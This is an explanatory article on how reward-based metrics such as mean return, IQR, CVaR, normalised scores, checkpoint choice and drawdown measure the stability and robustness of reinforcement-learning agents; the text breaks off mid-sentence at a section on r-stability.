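# How returns and scores measure the stability and robustness of reinforcement-learning agents, and what they miss

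## Returns, stability and robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to train programs that play chess, Go and video games, control robots and time traffic lights. Anyone who trains such a program wants to know whether the training went steadily or owed its result to luck (*stability*), and whether the finished program still works when conditions change (*robustness*). Researchers commonly measure both using the rewards that the program collects. Reward totals are popular largely because they are easy to record and every task in the field supplies them. But a total reduces a whole stretch of behaviour to one number, and different ways of summarising totals reveal different faults.

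### Agents, episodes and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. The usual beginner's example is pole balancing. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of test environments, describes the current version. A pole stands on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At every step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a push from those numbers.

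After each step the environment gives a *reward*, which here is always 1. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It starts with small random values for all four numbers and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The 500-step limit is a *cutoff*, which stops an episode that has not ended by itself.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. In its general form the sum includes a discount:

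$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum, so an agent that keeps the pole up for 200 steps gets 200 and one that reaches the 500-step cutoff gets 500. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the same two episodes have returns of about 87 and 99. Discounting thus removes most of the gap between a policy that drops the pole and one that never does. Some tasks have their own scoring, such as points in a game or a success rate, and researchers call the result a *score*.

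A new agent balances the pole badly, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy over many episodes to increase its returns. A *training run* is one complete training of an agent from scratch. Each run has its own *random seed*, the number from which the computer generates random-looking choices, including the initial settings of the agent's neural network, the pushes it tries, and the starting position of the pole. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different agents.

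*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, compares testing reinforcement-learning algorithms to studying laboratory rats. An algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies, and each agent it produces is like one rat. Individuals differ in what they start with and in what happens to them, so one rat's run through a maze is not enough to judge the subspecies.

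A *learning curve* plots the average return against training steps for one run. Patterson and colleagues show the curve of an agent learning a small maze that gives a reward of 1 at the goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent happened upon the goal early. It then stays near zero during an episode so long that discounting reduced the reward to almost nothing. By the end it hovers between 0.84 and 0.86, which corresponds to reaching the goal in 15 to 17 steps, so the final policy is close to optimal. Patterson and colleagues point out that this was one run, and the agent may have been lucky.

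### Summarising a set of returns

Take ten returns of 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000, from a task without pole balancing's ceiling of 500. Their mean is 550. The *standard deviation* expresses how far the individual returns typically lie from that mean:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i - \bar{G})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of returns and $\bar{G}$ their mean. The squared distances add up to 825,000. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives about 303.

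The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of returns, $\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{n}$, which here is about 96. It measures how precisely the sample estimates the mean, though on a graph it is easy to confuse with the standard deviation. If someone collects forty returns instead of ten and again finds a standard deviation of 303, the standard error halves to about 48, although the agent behaves no more consistently than before. Patterson and colleagues stress that with more runs the standard deviation converges to its true value, while the standard error approaches zero.

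A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of the numbers lies. The *interquartile range* (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the numbers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For the ten returns, a common interpolation method gives percentiles of 325 and 775, so the IQR is 450. Another textbook method uses the medians of the lower and upper halves, 300 and 800, which gives an IQR of 500. With small samples, it is worth stating the method used.

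*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst given share of outcomes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it for a share $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the level that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. The worst 20% of the ten returns are 100 and 200, so the CVaR at 20% is 150. The worst 5% would be half a return, which is a reminder that statements about rare failures need far more than ten observations.

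These summaries differ in how sensitive they are to a single poor return. If the lowest return were 0 instead of 100, the mean would fall from 550 to 540, the IQR would stay at 450, and the CVaR at 20% would fall from 150 to 100. Chan and colleagues use the IQR and the CVaR together because the IQR excludes the tail that the CVaR measures. They prefer the IQR to the standard deviation because returns during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, and the standard deviation describes such a distribution poorly.

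### Two properties, several vocabularies

The ten returns could be ten points along one learning curve, the final results of ten training runs, or ten episodes played by one trained policy. Their standard deviation is 303 in all three cases, but it means something different in each. Along one learning curve, it may largely reflect improvement, since an agent whose return rises steadily from 100 to 1,000 produces exactly these numbers. Across training runs, it measures how much the final return depends on the seed. Across episodes of one trained policy, it measures how much the return varies between episodes.

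*Stability* is how steady the return is during training, both within a run and across runs. *Robustness* is how well a trained policy maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in training. Repeated episodes under unchanged conditions strictly measure neither, but they provide the baseline for measuring any loss of robustness.

An agent can be stable in training without being robust, or robust without being stable. For example, a pole-balancing agent's average return might climb to 450, collapse to 80 and recover several times before its trainer saves a policy from a good stretch. That policy may still cope well with a heavier pole. Another agent's return might climb smoothly to 500 with every seed, but its policy drops the pole as soon as a sensor reading is off by two degrees. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto,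 Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a published plot of successful training may hide overfitting, meaning that the agent has fitted itself to the particular conditions of its training.

Authors do not keep to this division of words, and a reader has to check each time what somebody measured.

- Chan and colleagues reserve "stability" for variation within a run. Agreement between runs, or between episodes of a fixed policy, they call "reproducibility".
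- Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call agreement between runs "run-to-run robustness".
- *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) assesses the "robustness of learning" partly with a "learning stability index", the average squared change in performance from one episode to the next. It also compares learning curves with and without traffic incidents, which is much closer to robustness in the sense above.
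- The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robust methods, which train a policy for the worst disturbance in an allowed set, as a way of "ensuring stability" in adversarial or complex environments.

In control engineering, a system is stable if its state or output stays within bounds. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) notes this usage in work on safe reinforcement learning. Stability in this sense depends on where the cart and the pole go, and can be defined without reward. Statisticians call the IQR "robust" because a few extreme values barely change it, which is unrelated to the robustness of a policy.

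*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency across runs and robustness to perturbation (a deliberate disturbance) as separate dimensions, alongside predictability and safety. But the runs are repeated attempts by finished systems, so consistency in this sense does not cover the stability of training.

### How common reward-based metrics are

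Pullum (2022) gives the best available count of papers that measure or prove stability, robustness or resilience in reinforcement learning, in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*. She completed her searches in October 2020 and narrowed 16,015 items to 248 papers, only three of which concern resilience. She then sorted the measurements by whether they evaluated training or later testing and operation.

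Of the 85 entries for metrics taken inside training, 75 rested on the reward or the score, or 88%. The other ten were scattered over seven kinds of measurement, such as policy entropy (how random the agent's choices are) and the rate of convergence. Pullum names five kinds of reward or score metric, and pole balancing has a version of each:

- *magnitude*: the size of the return, say 450
- *mean and variance*: the average of a set of returns, and the square of their standard deviation
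- *variation in average reward*: for instance a fall from an average of 400 over one hundred episodes to 310 over the next hundred
- *time to threshold*: the number of training steps or episodes before performance first reaches a chosen level, for which Gymnasium's own mark in this task is 475
- *episode duration*: the number of steps an episode lasts, which in pole balancing equals the undiscounted return, because every step pays 1

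The review puts all five in a single row, so readers can't tell how the 75 entries divide among them or whether variance was more popular than time to threshold.

The 88% also applies only to training. Among the 147 entries for tests and operation, the largest group, with 39, used deviations or variation in performance measures other than precision, accuracy and recall, a category broad enough to include some returns. Error, failure and success rates followed with 28 entries, and errors in tracking or estimation with 23. So researchers who tested a finished policy used a wider range of measurements, many of them specific to the application, such as blood glucose and voltage violations. Of the 82 entries for theoretical approaches, 50 used Lyapunov theory, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles instead of diverging.

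Of the 75 reward-based entries, 67 come from papers on robustness and only 8 from papers on stability, which is a little surprising because all 75 concern the training phase. One reason is that authors use the two words interchangeably, as Pullum notes. Another is probably that many researchers disturb the environment while the agent trains and judge its robustness from the learning curve, much as the traffic-signal study does. Such a curve doesn't separate how well the agent learns under disturbance from how well the trained policy withstands it.

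Pullum also recorded what each method was supposed to be stable or robust against. Changes in the operating environment were the most common, with 41 of 204 entries. Thirty-five entries had no specifically stated objective, and 21 of those were papers on stability. Only five entries concerned differences in training data or initialisation, which would include the effect of the random seed.

Pullum's review, the source of the 88%, is a single-author preprint that covers literature only up to 2020. Because papers used the terms so differently, Pullum had to adopt her own definitions, and someone using other definitions would have sorted some papers differently. A paper with several kinds of metric counts once under each, so one paper can account for several entries. Some papers are also listed more than once. One article on controlling a nuclear steam supply system appears three times, and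 all three copies count towards the 50 for Lyapunov theory, though none is among the 75. Errors of this size would not overturn a majority of 75 in 85, but the smaller counts are rough.

There seems to be no later survey of the same scope. A narrower one, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), covers tasks in which several agents learn to work together. It found that a third of the published papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty and that there was no clear standard for the number of training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that researchers usually summarize their results as a mean or median across tasks, computed from a small number of runs.

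More recent works suggest that researchers still use these metrics but have added others. The contents of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still include the mean, the median, learning curves and time to threshold, along with the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and a section on metrics beyond reward. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a library for testing agents under deliberate attack, states that most studies in this area build their own evaluations and differ in their metrics and reporting.

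Each of the common metrics answers a fairly narrow question:

| Metric | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Magnitude of the return | How much reward did the agent collect in this episode? |
| Mean return | How much did it collect on average? |
| Variance or standard deviation | How far do the returns lie from their mean? |
| Standard error | How precisely does this sample fix the mean? |
| IQR | How wide is the middle half of the returns? |
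| CVaR | How low are the worst returns, on average? |
| Variation in average reward | How much does the average move as training goes on? |
| Time to threshold | How much training passes before performance first reaches a chosen level? |
| Episode duration | How many steps does an episode last? |

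## Recording returns so that they can be compared

A return of 450 means little unless the reader knows which episodes it came from, how much reward the task gives per step, and when in training researchers measured it. Researchers settle these details before they compute any mean or standard deviation, and often describe them in an appendix. Any one of them can change which of two agents looks better.

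Many algorithms discount later rewards while they learn, even on tasks where the goal is to maximize their plain sum. Patterson and colleagues treat such a discount as a setting inside the algorithm and advise reporting the undiscounted return. For the two pole-balancing episodes of 200 and 500 steps, the reported returns would be 200 and 500 instead of 87 and 99.

### Training returns and evaluation returns

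A learning agent has to try actions that are not yet known to be good, which is called *exploration*. Returns logged during training include the reward lost when these actions turn out badly. Researchers can instead pause learning at intervals and run the current policy for separate evaluation episodes, usually with exploration switched off. Patterson and colleagues call the training returns online returns and the evaluation returns offline returns.

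Evaluation returns and training returns can rank policies differently. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with an open stairwell. It earns 100 for arriving by a 20-step route along the stairwell's edge, 90 for arriving by a detour, and nothing if it falls. A policy that takes the edge route gets 100 in every evaluation episode. But if exploration during training adds a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, the robot arrives in only $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%, of its training episodes, and its average training return is about 60. A policy that takes the detour, where there is nothing to fall into, gets 90 in both cases, so it ranks below the edge policy on evaluation returns but above it on training returns.

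Whether training returns or evaluation returns are the better record depends on when the reward matters. If a company lets an agent learn on a working cooling plant, every bad hour costs money, so the training returns matter. If a team trains an agent in a simulator and then installs the frozen policy, failures during training do no harm, and evaluation returns are the better record. Patterson and colleagues list a common error: reporting evaluation returns while drawing conclusions about performance during learning.

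Recording training returns requires no extra episodes, so it is tempting to use them even where they are unsuitable. An agent may update its policy thousands of times within one long episode, so the return may not measure any single policy. Exploration can also make the return lower than the policy's true performance, and familiarity with the training conditions can make it higher. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often draw learning curves from training data to avoid running separate evaluations, although earlier work found such estimates optimistic. Chan and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of evaluation they used and how many episodes went into each evaluation.

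### Reward has no natural unit

In pole balancing, the designer chooses the reward of 1 per step. If the reward were 10 instead, every return would be ten times as large, and so would the standard deviation. The ten returns from 100 to 1,000 used earlier would run from 1,000 to 10,000, and their standard deviation would rise from 303 to 3,028. The best policy would stay the same, because multiplying every return by ten doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. A reader therefore can't judge steadiness from a standard deviation of 303 without knowing the scale of the rewards.

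Rescaling the rewards may still change training, because the size of the rewards affects how far each update moves a neural network. This is why the scaling result in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), which covers one family of algorithms, requires dividing the learning rate by $k$ when the rewards are multiplied by $k$.

Adding a constant to the reward is riskier. If the designer adds $c$ to the reward at every step, an undiscounted return $G$ from an episode of $T$ steps becomes

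$$G' = G + cT$$

so longer episodes gain more. Take a task that charges 1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. One policy goes straight there in 20 steps, while another wanders about until a cutoff at 200.

| Policy | Steps | Return at −1 per step | Return at 0 per step | Return at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wandering | 200 | −200 | 0 | 200 |

If each step's reward is −1, adding 1 to it makes the policies' returns equal, and adding 2 reverses their ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that after the same shift from −1 to +1, the best policy avoids the goal. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking if all possible episodes from a given state have equal length.

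Multiplying rewards by a positive constant does not, in general, change the best policy, but adding a constant can change it when some actions end the episode sooner than others. This exception is easy to overlook. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) contains a proof sketch that neither operation changes the best policy. The sketch relies on the added constant raising the value of every state by the same amount, which is not true when actions affect the episode's length.

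### Normalised scores

To compare or average results across tasks, researchers usually convert returns to a common scale:

$$z = \frac{G - L}{U - L}$$

where $L$ is a lower baseline, often the average return of random actions, and $U$ is an upper one. A score of 0 matches the lower baseline and a score of 1 the upper. Multiplying all returns and both baselines by ten leaves $z$ unchanged, as does adding the same amount to each. The formula does not undo a constant per step when episodes differ in length, because that adds a different amount to each return.

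*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) shows why such a conversion is necessary. In one benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, the return that counts as success is 12,000 for a reaching task and 700 for walking. In a plain average of returns, a 10% improvement at reaching (1,200 points) would count for more than learning to walk from scratch (700 points).

The meaning of a normalised score depends on its baselines. Atari video game results are customarily given as a *human-normalised score*, with the score from random play as $L$ and a human player's score as $U$. *ANO* (2026) lists these reference scores as 0 and 3,000 for Elevator Action, 380 and 4,000 for Carnival, and 400 and 3,000 for Air Raid. A raw score of 2,000 becomes 0.67, 0.45 and 0.62 respectively. Patterson and colleagues caution that people have to look at a screen and move their fingers, so a program that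 beats them many times over may owe part of its lead to having no such delays.

Robot simulations rarely have a human score, so the upper baseline is often another algorithm's result. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an upper value of 10,574 and describes it as the return of an optimal policy. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same number but labels it as the score of TD3, a learning algorithm from 2018. The second label is more informative because it shows that a normalized score of 1.0 means matching TD3 and that a better algorithm can exceed 1.0.

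The upper reference for normalizing returns can also be a known target. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step for up to 200 steps. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses −110, the average return at which the benchmark counts the task as solved, as its upper reference because no car can reach the theoretical maximum of 0. With −200 as the lower reference, a return of −155 scores 0.5. The same return would score 0.225 if the upper reference were 0.

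Some papers define scores meant to lie between 0 and 1. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses ordinary, unprotected agents as the upper baseline and gives the range as 0 to 1, but its formula does not enforce this, so any method that outperforms those agents scores above 1. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips scores to the range before multiplying them by 1,000. Clipping is a poor choice for studying stability because an agent that collapses to far below random play gets the same zero as one that plays at random, so the recorded score does not show how far performance fell.

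*Min-max normalisation* uses the lowest and highest returns observed in the experiment as $L$ and $U$. It needs no outside reference, but a single extreme return can stretch the scale for all agents. Suppose the observed returns run from 100 to 4,100. Agents with returns of 3,700 and 3,300 then score 0.9 and 0.8. If one evaluation had produced a return of −3,900, the same two agents would score 0.95 and 0.9, halving the gap between them. A range between two percentiles, discussed further under the spread between training runs, is less sensitive to extreme returns.

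Agents that earn more also tend to vary more, so Chan and colleagues divide their measures of variability by the agent's own performance. For training, they divide by the distance from the starting performance to the 95th percentile. That range may not be available for a finished policy, so they divide by the median return instead. For example, an IQR of 30 with a median of 300 becomes 0.1.

Dividing the IQR by the median is unreliable when the median is near zero. If four episodes have returns of −60, −20, 30 and 70, the median is 5 and the IQR is 70, so the ratio is 14. Adding a constant 100 to each return would raise the median to 105 and lower the ratio to 0.67, even though the agent's behaviour would be the same.

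Dividing the IQR by the median can rank policies in the wrong order when returns are negative. In Mountain Car, an IQR of 15 around a median of −150 gives −0.1, and an IQR of 30 around the same median gives −0.2, so sorting from low to high ranks the more erratic policy as the steadier one. Ignoring the minus sign doesn't help much, because if a policy's median improves from −180 to −110 while its IQR stays at 11, the ratio rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Dividing by a fixed range $U - L$ is safer for such tasks.

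### Which checkpoint gets the score

During training, researchers save copies of the policy at intervals, called *checkpoints*. Choosing which checkpoint to score can matter more than any of the decisions above. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compares eleven ways of training language-model agents. One run on a set of text-based household tasks reached a success rate of 85.0% at step 60 but ended at 51.4%, so its reported success depends heavily on the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The lower final score wasn't a chance result from one evaluation, since the last three evaluations averaged 50.5%.

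Recent papers follow quite different rules:

- *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) scores the final checkpoint. It accepts averaging over late checkpoints as legitimate but points out that this measures something else, namely performance over a stretch of the learning curve.
- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, average the last five checkpoints for most methods.
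- *ANO* averages over the last 2% of training steps.
- *SOAR* (2026), on robotic manipulation, averages the five highest evaluation scores of each run.
- *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* takes the single highest evaluation return of each run.

Taking the highest score has a statistical flaw. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each with a true expected return of 500. Every evaluation covers only a limited number of episodes, so the measured average misses the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 50. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of $n$ measurements is

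$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + \sigma d_n$$

where $\mu$ is the true value, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error, and $d_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws $d_n$ is about 1.54, which gives $500 + 50 \times 1.54 = 577$. No checkpoint is worth 577. The extra 77 comes entirely from picking the luckiest measurement, and it grows with the number of tries: twenty checkpoints would give about 593 and a hundred about 625. Evaluating each checkpoint on four times as many episodes would halve the error, and the ten-checkpoint figure would fall to about 538.

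Patterson and colleagues describe the same *maximisation bias* in tuning an algorithm's settings, where a researcher can report higher performance simply by trying more configurations.

The bias distorts comparisons because it raises the scores of noisier agents more. An agent whose checkpoints are all worth 520 and whose evaluations have an error of only 10 is better and more predictable than the agent above. But its expected best score is about 535, compared with 577 for the noisier agent. Real swings in performance raise the best score in a similar way. If only the best checkpoint counts, a run that alternates between 300 and 600 scores higher than a run that stays at 550.

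Zhang and colleagues found that the scoring rule changed which method ranked first. They compared methods on a task of moving one plate, with three training runs each. One imitation-learning method had the highest average peak, and a different one had the highest average over the last five checkpoints. They evaluated each of twenty checkpoints on 100 episodes, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points at a true success rate of 50%. If the errors were independent, the best of twenty equally good checkpoints would score about 9 points too high on average. The actual bias was probably smaller, because all the checkpoints faced the same 100 starting positions and so their errors were partly correlated.

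Someone who wants to deploy the best checkpoint can avoid an inflated score by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its performance on another. In the example with ten equal checkpoints, the winner would score 500 on average in fresh episodes. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) follows this procedure for language-model agents that work in a computer terminal, selecting checkpoints on validation tasks and reporting results on separate benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that a method that deteriorates late in training can still enter the comparison with an earlier, better checkpoint. The reported score then fairly measures the selected policy but does not measure stability, so the paper analyses the training curves separately.

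Testing on separate episodes can also show that selecting a checkpoint by its validation score made little difference. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for an agent on simulated shopping tasks. The checkpoint with the best validation score, from step 145, succeeded on 61.2% of the test tasks, and the final one, from step 150, succeeded on 61.9%. Each figure has a standard error of 1 point, so the results don't show that either checkpoint is better.

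*SOAR* bases its main results on the five highest scores, but it also tests the final checkpoints of its own method and a rival on new episodes. Its method still did better in all five groups of tasks, so its advantage did not depend on picking good checkpoints.

Echevarrieta and colleagues studied which policy from a training run to report, using one widely used type of algorithm on standard robot-control tasks. They found that the two policies commonly reported, the final one and the best of those evaluated periodically, can both be considerably worse than the best policy of the run. The best policy may have appeared between two evaluations, or a worse one may have scored higher by luck. They recommend using separate validation episodes to select the policy, within a fixed computing budget.

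*Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) combines several of these choices in its scoring rule. Cho and Xu propose a change to PPO, a popular training algorithm, and compare the modified algorithm with five existing methods on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. They train every method with both a three-layer and a seven-layer neural network, average the validation returns over the last 10% of training steps, and report the better of the two networks for each method and task. They then normalise this result by the lowest and highest validation returns that PPO reached on that task during training.

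Averaging over a final window avoids the upward bias of reporting the best checkpoint. Choosing the better of two networks reintroduces a little of that bias. If the two were equally good, the higher average would exceed the true value by about 0.56 standard errors on average. Every method chooses between two networks, so this inflates the scores more than it distorts the comparison. The normalisation is weaker, since it depends on PPO's single worst and single best evaluations. A score of 1 means matching PPO's best evaluation, which is harder than matching its usual final performance.

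### What the size of a return leaves out

Even a carefully recorded return does not show how the agent earned it. Two pole-balancing policies can both get the maximum of 500, one by holding the pole nearly upright and the other by letting it swing to 11 degrees and catching it each time. The episode ends if the pole tilts past 12 degrees, so a slight push would end the second policy's episode but barely affect the first's. Similarly, the evaluation return of 100 for the robot beside the stairwell would be no higher if its 20-step route ran a metre from the edge. If the designer has specified the reward badly, a high return may also come from behaviour the designer did not want.

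Recording measures other than reward fills part of this gap. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023), a thesis on steering around obstacles, reports the average return alongside the number of steps and the share of episodes solved, so readers can tell an agent that reaches the goal slowly from one that often fails to reach it. Patterson and colleagues recommend that most experiments include measures of behaviour, such as which states the agent visits. In pole balancing, logging the largest lean in each episode would distinguish the two policies with a return of 500.

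## Measuring fluctuation within a training run

The standard deviation of a learning curve reflects both improvement and fluctuation. Chan and colleagues designed three metrics that try to separate the two within a single run. They measure ordinary jitter, sudden drops, and declines from the best return so far.

Suppose ten evaluations of one run give these average returns:

100, 300, 500, 480, 700, 200, 650, 720, 710, 730

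The agent learns quickly, collapses at the sixth evaluation, recovers at the seventh and finishes at its highest level.

### Removing the trend

To measure jitter, Chan and colleagues first replace each return with its change since the previous evaluation, a step known as *differencing*:

$$\Delta_t = G_t - G_{t-1}$$

where $G_t$ is the average return at evaluation $t$. The example gives nine changes: +200, +200, −20, +220, −500, +450, +70, −10 and +20. Their 25th percentile is −10 and their 75th is 200, so the IQR is 210. For the agent that climbs evenly from 100 to 1,000, every change is +100 and the IQR is 0.

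Chan and colleagues compute this IQR in a window that slides along the curve, to get a value for each stage of training. With a window of five changes, the values in the example are 220, 240, 240, 230 and 80. The last value is the lowest even though its window contains both the collapse and the recovery, because the IQR ignores the extremes. If the sixth return had been 700 instead of 200, with no collapse, the IQR of all nine changes would still be 210.

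The two standard ways to remove a trend are differencing and subtracting a fitted line, and the choice depends on whether shocks persist. Subtracting a line makes sense if the return fluctuates around a fixed upward line, so that a bad evaluation has no effect on the next one. Differencing works better if shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, where an agent that loses 100 points tends to stay 100 points lower. Chan and colleagues used the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to check for persistent shocks in their runs on Atari games. They could reject persistent shocks in 72% of the runs before differencing and in 92% afterwards, and concluded that training curves are mostly accumulated shocks. That seems to overstate the result, since they could already reject persistent shocks in most of the raw curves.

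The other reasons for differencing are more convincing. The spread of raw returns counts improvement as variability, while the spread of changes in return measures how much those changes differ from the typical change. Differencing also has no settings, so nobody can pick the trend line that makes an algorithm look steadiest.

The method removes only a constant slope, so an agent that learns fast and then levels off gets a positive IQR even if its returns never fall. For example, returns of 100, 300, 500, 600, 650 and 660 give changes of 200, 200, 100, 50 and 10, with an IQR of 150. A short window reduces this effect.

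Differencing also amplifies evaluation errors. Suppose a policy is worth exactly 500 throughout training, and its evaluations have independent errors with a standard deviation of 50. Each change between evaluations combines two such errors, so the changes have a standard deviation of about 71 and, over a long run, an IQR of about 95, all of it from evaluation error. A researcher therefore needs to know how many episodes went into each evaluation before attributing the fluctuation to training.

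### Sudden drops and slow slides

The second metric is the CVaR of the changes, which is the average of the worst falls from one evaluation to the next. In the example, the worst 20% of the nine changes are −500 and −20, so the CVaR is −260. Chan and colleagues divide each change by the number of steps between the two evaluations, so that changes measured over 10,000 steps and over 50,000 steps are in the same unit.

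The third metric uses the *drawdown*, a measure borrowed from finance. It is the distance between the current return and the best return so far:

$$D_t = G_t - \max_{s \le t} G_s$$

The drawdown is 0 whenever the agent sets a new record. In the example, the ten drawdowns are 0, 0, 0, −20, 0, −500, −50, 0, −10 and 0. The worst 20% are −500 and −50, so the CVaR of drawdown is their mean, −275.

On this curve the two risk metrics nearly agree, because the drop came in one step. They differ when an agent forgets gradually. Suppose a run peaks at 700 and then loses 20 points at each of the next ten evaluations, ending at 500. Every change is −20, so the CVaR of the changes is only −20. The IQR of the changes is 0, the same as for a run that improves by equal steps. But the drawdown grows from −20 to −200, and the worst 20% of drawdowns average −190.

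| Curve | IQR of changes | CVaR of changes (worst 20%) | CVaR of drawdown (worst 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even climb from 100 to 1,000 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| The example | 210 | −260 | −275 |
| The example without its collapse | 210 | −35 | −35 |
| Slow slide from 700 to 500 | 0 | −20 | −190 |

The drawdown metric depends on how often researchers evaluate the agent. More evaluations raise the best return so far, just as they inflate the score of the best checkpoint. For the unchanging policy with a mean return of 500, the expected drawdown at the end of the run is −77 with ten evaluations and −125 with a hundred. Chan and colleagues advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency.

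They also state that the frequency does not bias their other metrics, as long as performance has no cyclical pattern. This is doubtful for the CVaR of the changes. In a random walk, doubling the distance between evaluations typically makes the changes only 1.4 times as large, so dividing them by the distance makes them look about 30% smaller. With pure evaluation noise, they would look 50% smaller. Sparse evaluation can also miss a collapse. Recording only the odd-numbered evaluations of the example would give 100, 500, 700, 650 and 710, with no fall larger than 50. It is therefore safer to keep the frequency fixed for all three metrics.

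### What the metrics showed in practice

Chan and colleagues first tried the metrics on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They ran each of five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) 30 times on each task. The paper's text mentions seven tasks but lists six. Each run lasted two million steps. They evaluated the agent every 1,000 steps and calculated the IQR over a window of 100,000 steps. They ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks, because returns from different tasks have different scales.

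SAC and TD3 had about equal median performance during training, the best of the algorithms compared. But SAC outperformed TD3 on every reliability metric during training, both within and between runs, a difference that is not visible in median returns alone.

The second experiment used existing data from four variants of DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games, with five runs on each of 60 games. Rainbow, one of the variants, had significantly better median performance than IQN, another variant. IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

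These results are good evidence that steadiness and performance are separate properties. They reveal less about how much the algorithms differ in steadiness, since an average rank doesn't show whether SAC's drops were half as deep as TD3's or only slightly shallower. The researchers had also tuned the robot-control algorithms for final performance, and different settings might have given a different order.

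Researchers still used the metrics in 2026. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on the dispersion metrics to study how the choice of reward function affects training. *Neetyabhas* (2026), which tests agents that set public policy in a simulated population, uses the IQR of the changes in a sliding window at the beginning, middle and end of training. Plain TD3 had the lowest dispersion, and the algorithms designed to account for uncertainty had more. According to the paper, uncertainty probably made their rewards fluctuate. If so, their higher dispersion doesn't prove that they learned less steadily, because the IQR does not separate fluctuating rewards from a fluctuating policy.

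### Smoothing

Many published learning curves are moving averages, in which each point is the mean of several recent evaluations. A three-point average of the example gives 300, 427, 560, 460, 517, 523, 693, 720. Averaging reduces the fall from 700 to 200 to a fall from 560 to 460.

*Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) plots the learning curves of the TD3 algorithm without smoothing. TD3 found policies with returns of about 3,500 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and reached the maximum of 1,000 on a version of pole balancing. In both tasks, a nearly optimal policy could become arbitrarily bad by the next evaluation. Each evaluation averaged 100 episodes, so a few unlucky episodes probably do not explain the deep drops.

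Tessler and colleagues then changed TD3 so that it replaced its reference policy only when a statistical test on ten episodes per policy indicated that the newer one was better. The modified algorithm had a smaller IQR of changes than the original throughout training. On the CVaR of the changes, a cruder variant, which kept whichever policy had the higher average and never re-evaluated the old one, scored about as well as the statistical test across all tasks combined, and no variant was best on every task.

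### Simpler stability scores

Some researchers prefer one number for the end of a run. Ororbia and Mali (2022), in *Active Predicting Coding*, propose *relative stability*, or r-stability, which compares recent performance with the best recent episode:

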